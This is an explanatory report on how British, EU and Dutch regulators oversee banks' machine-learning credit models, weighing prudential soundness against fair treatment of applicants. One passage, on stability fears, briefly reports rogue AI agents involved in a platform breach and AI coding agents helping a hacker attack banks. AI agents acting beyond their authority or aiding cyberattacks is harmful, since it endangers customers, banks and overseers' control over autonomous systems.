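Suppose a large British bank wants to use a machine-learning model to decide personal loan applications. The main prudential text is SS1/23, the PRA's 2023 supervisory statement on model risk management, which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks with permission to calculate their regulatory capital using their own models, so a small lender with a similar credit model may fall outside it.

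As under the American guidance, developers test the model and independent validators review it. The bank also enters the model in an inventory and ranks it by importance and complexity. The board approves the overall framework for managing model risk, and a named senior manager is responsible for it. If the validators find weaknesses, the bank limits the model's use or adds a safety margin to its results.

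SS1/23 gives banks more room to consider effects on applicants than the American guidance does. Its definition of model risk includes breaking the law and damage to the bank's reputation, as well as a weaker financial position. The American agencies narrowed theirs to financial consequences in April 2026. The PRA also lets a bank measure a model's importance by the number of customers it affects. A £200 million loan book is small compared with a bank's mortgages, but if 80,000 people a year apply for those loans, the model might rank fairly high. For complex AI models, the bank may also consider how well the results can be explained and whether the data or the designers' choices introduced bias. According to a summary of the Bank of England's position on Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's site, the principles apply to any technology, but the Bank deliberately included factors that matter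 for AI.

The FCA's main text is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. The Duty does not mention AI, but the law firm Linklaters (2026) says it could steer firms towards telling customers about their use of AI, or towards making sure that AI does not discriminate against vulnerable people. This effect is uncertain because the Duty does not set a maximum gap in approval rates between groups.

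The FCA's credit rules require lenders to assess affordability as well as the chance of default. The FCA considers it a bad outcome when a borrower repays by skipping meals or taking out another loan, even though the bank gets its money back. Equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. British lenders therefore still have to justify disparities between groups that American credit regulation no longer covers, although the Equality and Human Rights Commission, rather than the FCA, enforces equality law.

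Finally, both authorities can hold individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the most senior people in a bank need a regulator's approval and have written lists of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area one of them runs, a regulator can take action against that person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The authority whose rules created a post leads on approving the person who fills it. In our bank, the chief risk officer holds a PRA post and the head of compliance holds an FCA post.

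### One instruction or two

On much of this the bank effectively receives one instruction. Both authorities want good data, documentation, testing and a named person in charge.

The two regulators' instructions differ on model features that raise profits. Suppose the model also sets interest rates, and it charges customers who rarely compare lenders more than their risk justifies. The extra income makes the bank sounder, but the higher rate is a problem under the Consumer Duty, which requires the price to be fair value for the customer.

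They can also differ over speed. Suppose the FCA finds in March that the model refuses too many people with irregular incomes, and wants the harm to stop within weeks. Retraining the model is the obvious fix, but a material change ordinarily needs a new independent validation, which could take until June. In the meantime, the bank can satisfy both authorities by paying staff to review those refusals by hand.

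Neither regulator gives the bank a threshold for the trade-off that Upstart and its monitor could not resolve. The PRA has no rule that a default rate of 4.3 percent is too high, as long as the bank has forecast it properly and holds enough capital, and the FCA has no rule that an adverse impact ratio of 0.60 is too low. If the chief risk officer prefers Model A because fewer borrowers default, and the head of compliance prefers Model B because it treats applicants more evenly, each can show a good record to the regulator that oversees their role. The bank's executives have to choose between the models, possibly without any public official seeing the choice.

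### What the authorities have done together

The Bank and the FCA began joint work on AI with a survey of firms in 2019. In October 2020 they opened the AI Public-Private Forum, which brought together experts from finance, technology and universities for a year of quarterly meetings and workshops. The forum's final report, published in February 2022, said firms wanted regulators to help them adopt AI safely.

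The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), a discussion paper written with the PRA and the FCA, followed in October. It sorts the risks of AI by the authorities' objectives: consumer protection, competition, the soundness of firms, and financial stability and market integrity. It also traces those risks to data, models and governance, and explains that a problem with data can affect a model and then the whole firm. This helps show how the mandates overlap, because a single flaw can fall under several objectives. The paper warns, for instance, that firms might use AI to exploit customers' behavioral biases, and that models might become correlated and lead everyone to sell at once in a crisis.

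The paper does not cover what to do when fixing a problem under one objective makes another worse. The authorities mostly clarified how existing rules apply to AI and looked for gaps, an approach that firms broadly supported. In replies that the authorities summarized a year later, most respondents did not want a regulatory definition of AI, and many asked for closer coordination among regulators.

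Many of the figures in the British debate come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in November 2024. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75 percent were already using AI and another 10 percent planned to within three years. The firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in importance and 16 percent as high. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Just 34 percent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 percent said they partly understood it. Firms named cyberattacks as the largest risk to the financial system, both then and in three years' time.

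The firms assigned these ratings themselves, and a firm naturally judges a system's importance by its effect on the business. A system that decides a few thousand small loans could easily be rated low. The headline figures also cover firms and uses, not customers, so they do not show how many people an AI system turned down.

In 2025 the two authorities started the AI Consortium to succeed the earlier forum. People from industry, universities and civil society discuss AI there with officials, but the Consortium is advisory and cannot make rules. The FCA also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", in which firms can try out AI with data and computing power that the regulator arranges. The sandbox had 132 applications in 2025, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA issues more investment fraud warnings despite crime crackdown*. That year the FCA and the PRA also set up a unit to help growing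 firms. Since 2023, both have had a secondary legal objective to support the economy's growth and international competitiveness. This gives them a shared reason to encourage AI, although each has its own reasons to worry about it.

Most of this work has produced information, discussion and opportunities to experiment. SS1/23, which the PRA issued alone, is the clearest example of a text that changed what banks must do about their models.

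### The Treasury Committee's complaint

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The inquiry mainly asked whether the regulators were doing enough, and the committee's report of January 20, 2026 concluded that they were not. *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026) quotes the committee as calling the regulators' policy a "wait-and-see approach" and reports that insurers and international banks had adopted AI most.

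SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists the committee's concerns about harm to consumers. Customers may not be able to find out how an AI system reached a decision about them. Disadvantaged people may lose access to financial products. People also get financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT, which no financial regulator supervises, and criminals can use AI for fraud. The committee's concerns about financial stability included cyberattacks, dependence on a few American technology companies, and trading systems that all react to bad news in the same way.

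The committee made three main demands. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" before the end of the year, which would put them under the financial regulators' direct oversight.

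The industry mostly liked the existing approach. Linklaters argues that new guidance would overlap with already extensive rules, and that firms would have to treat it as binding whatever the FCA called it. This has some merit, since a small lender gains little from a third document telling it to test its models. But the existing texts do not say how large a gap in approvals a lender may accept or how much accuracy it should give up to narrow one, so guidance on those questions would not duplicate them.

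The committee also treated the two mandates differently. For stability, it asked the authorities to test the system and supervise the suppliers, while for consumers it asked them to explain existing rules. In a recession, a bank's AI model may start refusing loans to people who would still have repaid. A stress test could serve both mandates by reporting those refusals alongside the bank's losses, which would show officials the trade-off that banks now make privately.

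### The regulators' replies

The committee published the replies on April 16, 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow summarized them. The Bank denied taking a wait-and-see approach. It pointed to its 2023 model risk principles, which it intended to build on during 2026, and said that PRA supervisors would question banks closely about AI that year. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the financial system as a whole, had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank and foreign counterparts were also developing simulations of AI trading agents to learn when the agents might start to herd. These simulations come closer than anything else in the Bank's reply to the stress tests that the committee wanted.

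The FCA's reply relied more on what already existed. It cited its talks with industry, the sandbox and the AI Update, a 2024 document that explains how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to AI. It welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. It also mentioned the Mills Review, which is studying how AI will change retail financial services into the 2030s.

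The Treasury said that existing rules already oblige firms to manage the risks of AI and that it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties in 2026. In its annual report, which covers events up to May 2026, the PRA said officials were still gathering evidence for several possible designations. The authorities will oversee designated providers jointly and have already signed another *Memorandum of Understanding* on how to do so. However, the Treasury can designate a provider only if it is satisfied that a failure or disruption there could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A company whose credit model led forty lenders to refuse thousands of applicants unfairly would not meet that test unless the refusals also threatened stability or confidence.

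The rules on personal responsibility are meanwhile getting lighter. According to the PRA's report, the PRA and the FCA helped the Treasury prepare changes that Parliament was considering to the senior managers regime. The changes would reduce the number of senior manager applications that regulators must decide. They would also remove from legislation the certification part of the regime, under which firms themselves vouch for less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm. Banks had complained for years about the paperwork. But the timing is awkward because both authorities rely on this regime to hold individuals accountable for AI, and the committee had asked for more clarity about it.

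### Frontier models and the turn to stability

By October 2026 the supervisors' most urgent questions about AI concerned hacking and loss of control. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, Reuters, October 13, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter, some of whom feared that cyberattacks or rogue AI agents could undermine global financial stability. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because rapid advances in AI might cause serious disruption sooner than expected. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether AI agents helped defend them against hackers, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

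Recent incidents explain the change. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker behind an attack on South Korean banks was probably a person in China who had help from Anthropic's Claude Code and an AI agent developed in China. Rogue OpenAI agents had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unnamed senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage to banks and markets within six months. This is one person's fear, but supervisors cannot wait for better evidence before asking whether a bank could restore its payment systems.

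In its April reply, the FCA also said that it was looking for new ways to help protect the country against adversaries who use AI in cyberattacks. The PRA, whose headcount had fallen, told Parliament that it had moved resources to the greatest risks to safety and soundness. In the year to February 2026 it ordered 14 reviews of firms by outside experts, half as many as the year before, but the number covering technology and information management rose from none to two.

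None of this proves that supervisors have neglected unfair credit models. Anand and colleagues were writing about stability, so they had no reason to report on fair lending. Much of the stability work also helps individuals, since people cannot get their wages or buy food if their bank cannot recover from an attack. But the same specialists often understand both stability and fairness problems, and a supervisor who spends the autumn on recovery plans has less time to examine loan approval rates.

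Recovery planning can also hurt applicants directly. Suppose hackers break into the company that supplies a bank's credit model, and the bank's plan says to switch the model off and return to an old scorecard. For the PRA, this is the right response. But if the bank gets 100,000 applications a month and the scorecard approves 44 percent of them, compared with the model's 50 percent, 6,000 fewer people get a loan each month. Most of them probably have short credit histories, which old scorecards are often poor at assessing. The FCA could reasonably ask the bank to have staff review those refusals or to set a date for ending the fallback, and it should ask when the bank is writing the plan.

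## European Union: credit scoring under the AI Act and banking law

While British regulators apply their existing rules to banks' AI, the European Union has added a separate law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act covers the risks a bank's credit model poses to the people it scores, while EU banking law covers the risks the same model poses to the bank. This overlap matters to most EU banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for the EU's bank supervisors, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92 percent of EU banks already used some kind of AI.

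### Which models are high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(2) and point 5(b) of Annex III, these include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores. Point 5(b) excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, also excludes models that banks use under EU law to calculate how much capital they must hold. One team can therefore face different rules for models built from much the same payment records.

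| What the model does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Decides whether a person gets a loan | Yes |
| Flags a payment as possible fraud | No |
| Estimates losses to set the bank's capital | No |
| Decides whether a company gets a loan | No |

Lawmakers included credit scores in this part of the Act because the scores affect whether people can get money, housing, electricity or a phone contract. A fraud model that blocks an innocent person's account can do comparable damage, but these provisions do not help the Dutch customers who lost accounts over money-laundering checks.

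A bank cannot easily avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification by arguing that its credit model is harmless. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates them automatically from their personal data, and a credit model does this even if an employee signs every refusal.

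A bank that builds its own credit model must run a risk management system (Article 9), use representative training data and look for bias (Article 10), and ensure that people can oversee the model (Article 14). It must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27). These duties concern harm to people. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not the risk of an unexpected rise in defaults.

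The duties for credit scoring are now due to apply on December 2, 2027. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that firms can follow to show compliance, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

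If a bank starts using its model before that date, Article 111 applies the high-risk rules only if the bank significantly changes the model's design afterwards. This creates an awkward incentive to leave old models alone, because rebuilding one to narrow a gap in approvals could bring it under those rules.

### One model for lending and capital

Suppose a large Dutch bank uses one model to estimate each personal loan applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 6 percent, and it also uses the estimates to calculate its minimum capital. Classification under the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, so the loan decisions almost certainly make the model high-risk, whatever else the bank does with it.

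Banking law discourages a bank from building a second model just for capital. Under Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, a bank may use its own estimates to calculate capital requirements only if they also play an essential role in approving credit. A bank that does not trust its estimates enough to lend on them should not be allowed to hold less capital because of them. The AI Act's exemption for capital models therefore helps banks less than it appears to, since banking law encourages them to use the same estimates for capital and lending.

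Comparing the earlier Models A and B shows how much a fairer model might affect a bank's capital requirement. Model B approves more applicants from a protected group. The EU's formula estimates how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. It then subtracts the defaults the bank already expects and multiplies the result by the share of a loan the bank loses when a borrower defaults. The table assumes €2 billion of loans, a 70 percent loss on each default, and the average default rate for every loan.

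| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Defaults in a one-in-1,000 year | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Expected losses per year | €56.0 million | €60.2 million |
| Minimum capital | €162 million | €163 million |

Beyond the extra losses, Model B requires only about €1 million more capital, because the capital formula assumes that riskier consumers' defaults depend less on the state of the economy. A prudential regulator could accept Model B fairly easily, as long as the bank forecasts its defaults honestly.

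The harder problem is changing a model that is already in use. Suppose the bank finds that its model predicts a 5 percent default rate among people who have recently moved, many of them migrants, when only 3.5 percent default. It has been refusing some people it should have accepted. If the authority enforcing the AI Act finds a breach, Article 79 lets it order a correction within at most 15 working days. But the bank needs its prudential supervisor's permission to make a material change to a model used to calculate its capital requirements, and getting permission commonly takes months.

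As in the British example, staff could review the refusals by hand in the meantime. But the bank's loan decisions would then depart from the estimates used to set its capital requirements, and it would have to justify each exception to its examiners.

### How the Act joins the two mandates

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the national authority that already supervises a bank under financial services law is also the market surveillance authority for the bank's high-risk AI system, provided the system is directly connected with a financial service. Article 74(7) lets a country choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. The 2026 amendments kept both paragraphs, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

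Banks can also meet some of the Act's duties through their existing procedures. Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the banking rules on internal governance automatically meets the requirement for a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Article 9(10) lets a bank combine its AI risk management with the risk management banking law already requires, but that work must still cover harm to people, so showing that the model forecasts defaults well is not enough.

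Where banks already report incidents under equivalent EU rules, Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits their reports under the Act to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a bank's loan system crashes, the bank reports it under the EU's rules on IT resilience. If the model has unlawfully discriminated, the bank reports it to the market surveillance authority, which must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

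The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under Article 74(7), national authorities should also tell the ECB without delay about anything they find that may matter for its prudential work. For example, an official checking a credit model for bias might find incorrect income records, which would also distort the bank's capital calculations.

The article has no matching provision for the ECB to pass on its own findings. In its opinion on the omnibus, the ECB noted that it need not apply the AI Act in its supervision, but called close coordination essential because it oversees banks' IT risks. It also recommended an explicit legal basis for sharing information in both directions, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. The amended Article 74(7) still covers only one direction. This gap matters for applicants because ECB examiners who see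 that a model overestimates defaults in one group have little reason of their own to pursue the error, since it makes the bank slightly safer.

Lawmakers made larger changes to the powers of equality bodies and data-protection authorities. As passed in 2024, Article 77 let these bodies request documents on a high-risk system directly from a bank. They now have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the bank if necessary and provide them without undue delay. If the documents do not settle whether the bank broke the law, the body can ask the authority to organize a technical test of the system.

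This power could help an equality body like the Dutch College voor de Rechten van de Mens, which rarely gets to examine a bank's model. It covers only the systems listed in Annex III, so the College could use it for a credit model but not for the monitoring software that flags suspicious payments.

The new route also requires an equality body to go through a bank's financial supervisor to get the evidence. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* reports that the EU's data-protection bodies supported a central point of contact. But CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that they wanted the law to make clear that the market surveillance authorities' role was administrative. The final text preserves the rights bodies' independence and existing powers. It also limits their access to documents they need for their work, which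 leaves some room for a supervisor to object.

Supervision is more divided when a bank buys its credit model from a technology company. If the company built the system on its own general-purpose AI model, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises the company under the amended Article 75(1), while the national authority still supervises the bank that uses the system. The article exempts financial institutions' own systems, which the institutions' usual supervisors continue to oversee.

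### The European Banking Authority's mapping

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the Act's high-risk duties with EU banking and payments law. The duties included risk management, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and the right to an explanation. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) describes how the EBA rated the fit between these duties and the existing rules. The only duties rated "fully aligned", meaning substantively identical, were the right to an explanation in the AI Act and its counterpart in the EU's consumer credit directive. Most of the others were "partially aligned" or "complementary", and the EBA left about a third unrated because banking law had nothing comparable.

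The EBA concluded that there were "no significant contradictions" between the AI Act and EU banking law, though it said that their goals may need balancing and that banks would have to put some effort into combining the two. According to Linklaters, the EBA saw no need for new or revised guidelines. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities, advise the AI Office, and take part in an AI Board subgroup on financial services.

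Four days later the European Parliament took a similar view in a resolution, calling existing financial law mainly sufficient for current uses of AI and asking for clear guidance rather than new legislation. The Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but they were still drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

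The EBA's finding is correct but limited. No EU banking rule requires a lender to discriminate, and nothing in the AI Act requires it to lend to people who cannot repay. But comparing duties this way reveals a contradiction only when one law forbids what another requires. It would not reveal a dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor, which was over how much accuracy to give up.

The AI Act does not settle that disagreement either. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and under Article 9(8) the bank must test its model against thresholds it defined in advance. Neither sets a maximum gap in approvals or a minimum accuracy. Like the British and Dutch rules, EU equality law requires the bank to justify an ethnic gap in approvals as necessary. A court might decide that Model A was unnecessary because Model B existed, but the bank has to choose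 between them long before a court would rule.

Some conflicts have a technical solution. Article 179 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to add a safety margin to its default estimates, and the margin is larger when data are thin. Suppose a bank has few records on recent migrants, estimates that 5 percent of them will default, and adds a margin of 1.5 points. The resulting 6.5 percent is sensibly cautious for calculating capital. But if the bank also uses that figure for lending and refuses applicants above 6 percent, it will refuse the whole group. It can avoid this by using the margin only for capital, if it can justify the difference to its supervisor. Someone has to notice the problem first, though, and a prudential examiner might see the margin only as caution.

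Testing for bias is also difficult because European banks generally have no record of their customers' ethnicity. The omnibus moved the relevant rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The rule allows a bank to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. Direct data would be better than estimates like Upstart's, but the bank must keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Its validators may therefore have to collect the data again to repeat the test a year later, and an outside monitor like Upstart's probably could not receive them.

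The 15-day deadline is the clearest counterexample to the EBA's conclusion, because a bank can meet it only by using a workaround while it waits for permission to fix the model.

Banks may also be less ready to combine the two sets of rules than the EBA assumed. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection. About half had introduced special policies or committees for AI, Linklaters reports, but the ECB found that their risk, compliance and audit staff needed to do more to oversee it. It also found that only a few had adapted their data standards to AI models.

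### What an applicant can find out

Courts have done more than supervisors to define a lender's duties to applicants it refuses. The two main rulings concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person.

The first case began when a lender refused a loan to a German applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency described in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation,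 since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

Such decisions are legal only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The ruling therefore weakens the defense that a human made the final decision, at least when the human nearly always follows the score.

In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. A lender could say, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's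 monthly income had been €200 higher.

If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. This is a sensible way to handle secrecy and resembles what the Dutch complaints body Kifid does with closed accounts, but the applicant has to pursue the matter.

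Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, where other EU law does not already provide one. Unlike the GDPR rule, it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A refused applicant could use the explanation to correct a wrong income record, but not to find out whether the bank refuses one group more often than another, which requires access to many applications. Few customers know enough to ask for an explanation. DNB and the AFM, the Dutch prudential and conduct regulators, found that only 6 percent of Dutch people had a clear picture of how their own bank used AI, according to *AI literacy and certification in the financial sector* (2026), a page by the certification company SAIG.

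### The Dutch dispute over who supervises

Article 74(6) assigns market surveillance to a bank's financial supervisor, but the Netherlands has two, DNB and the AFM. In a joint 2024 report, both expected to monitor compliance with the Act. After interviewing banks, payment firms, insurers and pension administrators, they concluded that existing rules applied to AI in full but that they needed more expertise. The Dutch regulators' joint advice to the government, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), recommended making DNB, the AFM and the data-protection authority market surveillance authorities.

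The Dutch government accepted most of this in April 2026. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat proposed ten authorities in all, so that firms would mostly deal with supervisors they already knew. DNB and the AFM would supervise credit scoring in financial services, and the data-protection authority would supervise all other credit scoring, probably including cases like the Austrian phone contract. The draft bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, lists all three authorities in Article 2.2 and leaves the division of firms among them to a ministerial regulation.

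The AFM's assessment of the bill, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), describes how the government intended to divide supervision of credit models between the AFM and DNB. The AFM would check the models at its roughly 6,600 licensees, which include about 85 consumer lenders and 60 mortgage lenders but are mostly advisers and intermediaries. DNB would check the models at its own licensees, about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds. At DNB's licensees, the AFM would enforce only the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI and some of the Act's bans, such as the one on manipulating customers.

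A loan model at one of the largest Dutch banks would then have at least five supervisors.

| Question about the model | Authority |
|---|---|
| Is it sound enough to set the bank's capital? | ECB, working with DNB |
| Does it meet the AI Act's high-risk rules? | DNB |
| Does the bank lend responsibly? | AFM |
| Does it handle personal data lawfully? | Data-protection authority |
| Does it discriminate? | College voor de Rechten van de Mens |

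The AFM objected to the second row. It argued that the Act exists to protect fundamental rights, including consumer protection, and that this fully matches its own mandate, which centers on the individual's interests. Under the bill, the prudential regulator would enforce those protections at every bank. The AFM considered this inconsistent with the twin peaks model and an obstacle to effective supervision. It wanted the law to make both authorities responsible for the bans and the high-risk rules, with DNB as prudential regulator and the AFM as conduct regulator.

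DNB and the AFM would apply the same credit-scoring rules to different lenders, so they could interpret them differently. If a bank misled customers, the AFM would handle the breach, but the cause might be in an AI system that only DNB could examine. The AFM wanted a cooperation agreement to prevent these problems, and asked for the right to use information it obtains under the AI Act in its other supervision.

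The AFM has the better argument about purpose. Bias in a credit model mostly hurts the people refused, and DNB's pressure on banks over money laundering shows how a supervisor with a different priority can overlook them. But the AFM was also defending its own remit, and its proposal would give two authorities power over the same rules. If DNB accepted Model A and the AFM demanded Model B, the bank would need to know whose order prevailed. In its letter, the AFM calls for consistent interpretation but proposes no procedure for resolving a deadlock. The government's division avoids conflicting orders by excluding one of the two authorities.

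Staffing would limit either arrangement. The AFM had budgeted for four full-time staff on the AI Act and already believed this was too few. It also warned that it could hardly reuse its existing methods for supervising financial products and would have to build new expertise to check bias testing and explainability.

The Dutch banks' association, Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken, asked in *Uitvoeringswet AIV* (2026) why DNB and the AFM would not also supervise the AI that banks use to manage staff, which the bill leaves to the data-protection authority. Members of parliament from the VVD, a center-right party, worried that spreading supervision so widely would make it inefficient and inconsistent, according to a Tweede Kamer document.

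The government knew that the law would probably miss the EU's deadline of August 2, 2026 for setting up market surveillance authorities, and accepted the delay so that it could design the system carefully. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but the AFM cannot enforce them until the law names it. Meanwhile, using its existing powers, the AFM announced closer supervision of AI in January 2026 and asked firms to list their AI applications, record how their systems reach decisions, report incidents and strengthen their model risk management (AFM, *More intensive supervision of cyber resilience and AI*, 2026). As a conduct regulator, it can therefore still ask a bank about its credit model under ordinary financial law, even if the bill leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules to DNB.

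## Regulators' forums and single authorities: Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore

The Dutch plan avoids conflicting orders by putting each lender's credit model under a single authority. Other governments have mostly left regulators' powers unchanged and relied on forums, where regulators do joint research, share information and occasionally answer a firm jointly. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the prudential and the conduct regulator, so there is no need to bring the two together.

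### A British forum without the prudential regulator

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) started in 2020. Its members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes it as "a voluntary forum for collaboration". It has a core team of 16 and cannot make rules or give orders.

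The PRA does not belong to the forum. If the FCA wanted a bank to use the fairer Model B from the earlier hypothetical and the PRA worried about the extra defaults, the forum would hear only the FCA's side. The two regulators would have to resolve the disagreement under their own memorandum, because the sums are far too small for the PRA to use its veto.

The FCA usually supervises both the soundness and the conduct of British lenders that take no deposits. It prudentially supervises around 41,000 firms, nearly as many as the 42,000 or so whose conduct it regulates. So a British online lender, unlike a British bank, already has something like the Singaporean arrangement.

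Most of the forum's joint AI work has been research. In 2024 and 2025 it surveyed 750 organisations that develop or use generative AI. It also surveyed 4,000 consumers, 70 percent of whom wanted developers to do more to stop the tools from creating harmful content. The DRCF estimates that pooling AI research probably saved each member £200,000. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, who chaired the forum that year, said members had also examined how regulators understand fairness and transparency. Under data-protection law, fairness is about how an organisation uses people's information, but under the Consumer Duty the FCA also considers whether the price is fair, so a lender could satisfy the ICO and still overcharge its customers.

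The regulators came closest to an aligned rule in March 2025, when the ICO and the CMA published a joint view on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products. They said their rules supported both open and closed release of these models. That helps developers but has little to do with lending. For 2026 and 2027, the DRCF (2026) plans research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them.

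### Thirty questions to the Hub

From April 2024 to March 2025 the forum ran the government-funded AI and Digital Hub, which gave free, informal advice to firms whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF reported the results in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), which is unusually frank for a report by regulators on their own project.

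Thirty firms applied. Nine got full answers and 11 got partial help, and the rest did not meet the criteria or dropped out of contact. The regulators had aimed to answer within 56 days, but accepted applicants waited between 93 and 169 days. The whole project cost £1.27 million, including preparation and a marketing campaign, or about £63,000 for each firm helped.

The DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025) is a published answer to a firm that had built software to take notes in financial advisers' meetings, draft documents such as the letters explaining why a product suits a client, and update client records. The firm asked whether it needed FCA authorization and how to comply with data-protection law. The FCA wrote two parts of the answer and the ICO wrote the third, each taking responsibility only for its own part. The FCA told the firm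 that its work might count as arranging investment deals, pointed it to the guidance, and left it to decide whether it needed authorization. The advice did not stop any regulator from taking action later.

A start-up that had never heard of these rules would find that useful, but it only puts two regulators' answers side by side, and a law firm could have written much of it.

Other answers came closer to combining mandates. One firm, which uses AI to check marketing material, asked whether a financial advertisement had to meet the same standards online and on television, and the FCA and Ofcom explained how their rules intersect. Another firm uses AI to prevent outages caused by faulty third-party software. According to the DRCF's *Case Studies*, all four regulators answered it and explained why resilience matters for financial stability before turning to data protection and consumer law.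 None of the seven answers listed in the annual report concerned a model that decides who gets a loan.

The delays occurred because some applicants could not say exactly what they wanted to know, some of the relevant policy was still changing, and every regulator involved had to approve each answer through its own sign-off procedure. The four regulators' different views on how much risk was acceptable in informal advice also contributed. The staff gradually became more comfortable showing each other early drafts, so they found the points that needed negotiation sooner. They concede that "fully cohesive responses" remained an ambition.

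The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot independently. Firms told the evaluators that they understood the rules better, felt more confident in their decisions, and saved time and money. One firm made Britain its priority market after getting its advice. The evaluators also found that regulators had gained confidence in each other. This is decent evidence that the Hub was worth having, but it comes mostly from a handful of firms that had just received free help, and none of it shows how the Hub affected their customers.

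The evaluators recommended a modestly larger hub with additional services such as regulatory sprints. In October 2025 the forum launched a Thematic Innovation Hub instead of reopening the old one. The new hub's first series covered AI agents (DRCF, 2026), and in March 2026 the forum's members published a joint paper on the subject, *The Future of Agentic AI*.

### Canada: a joint report that was not guidance

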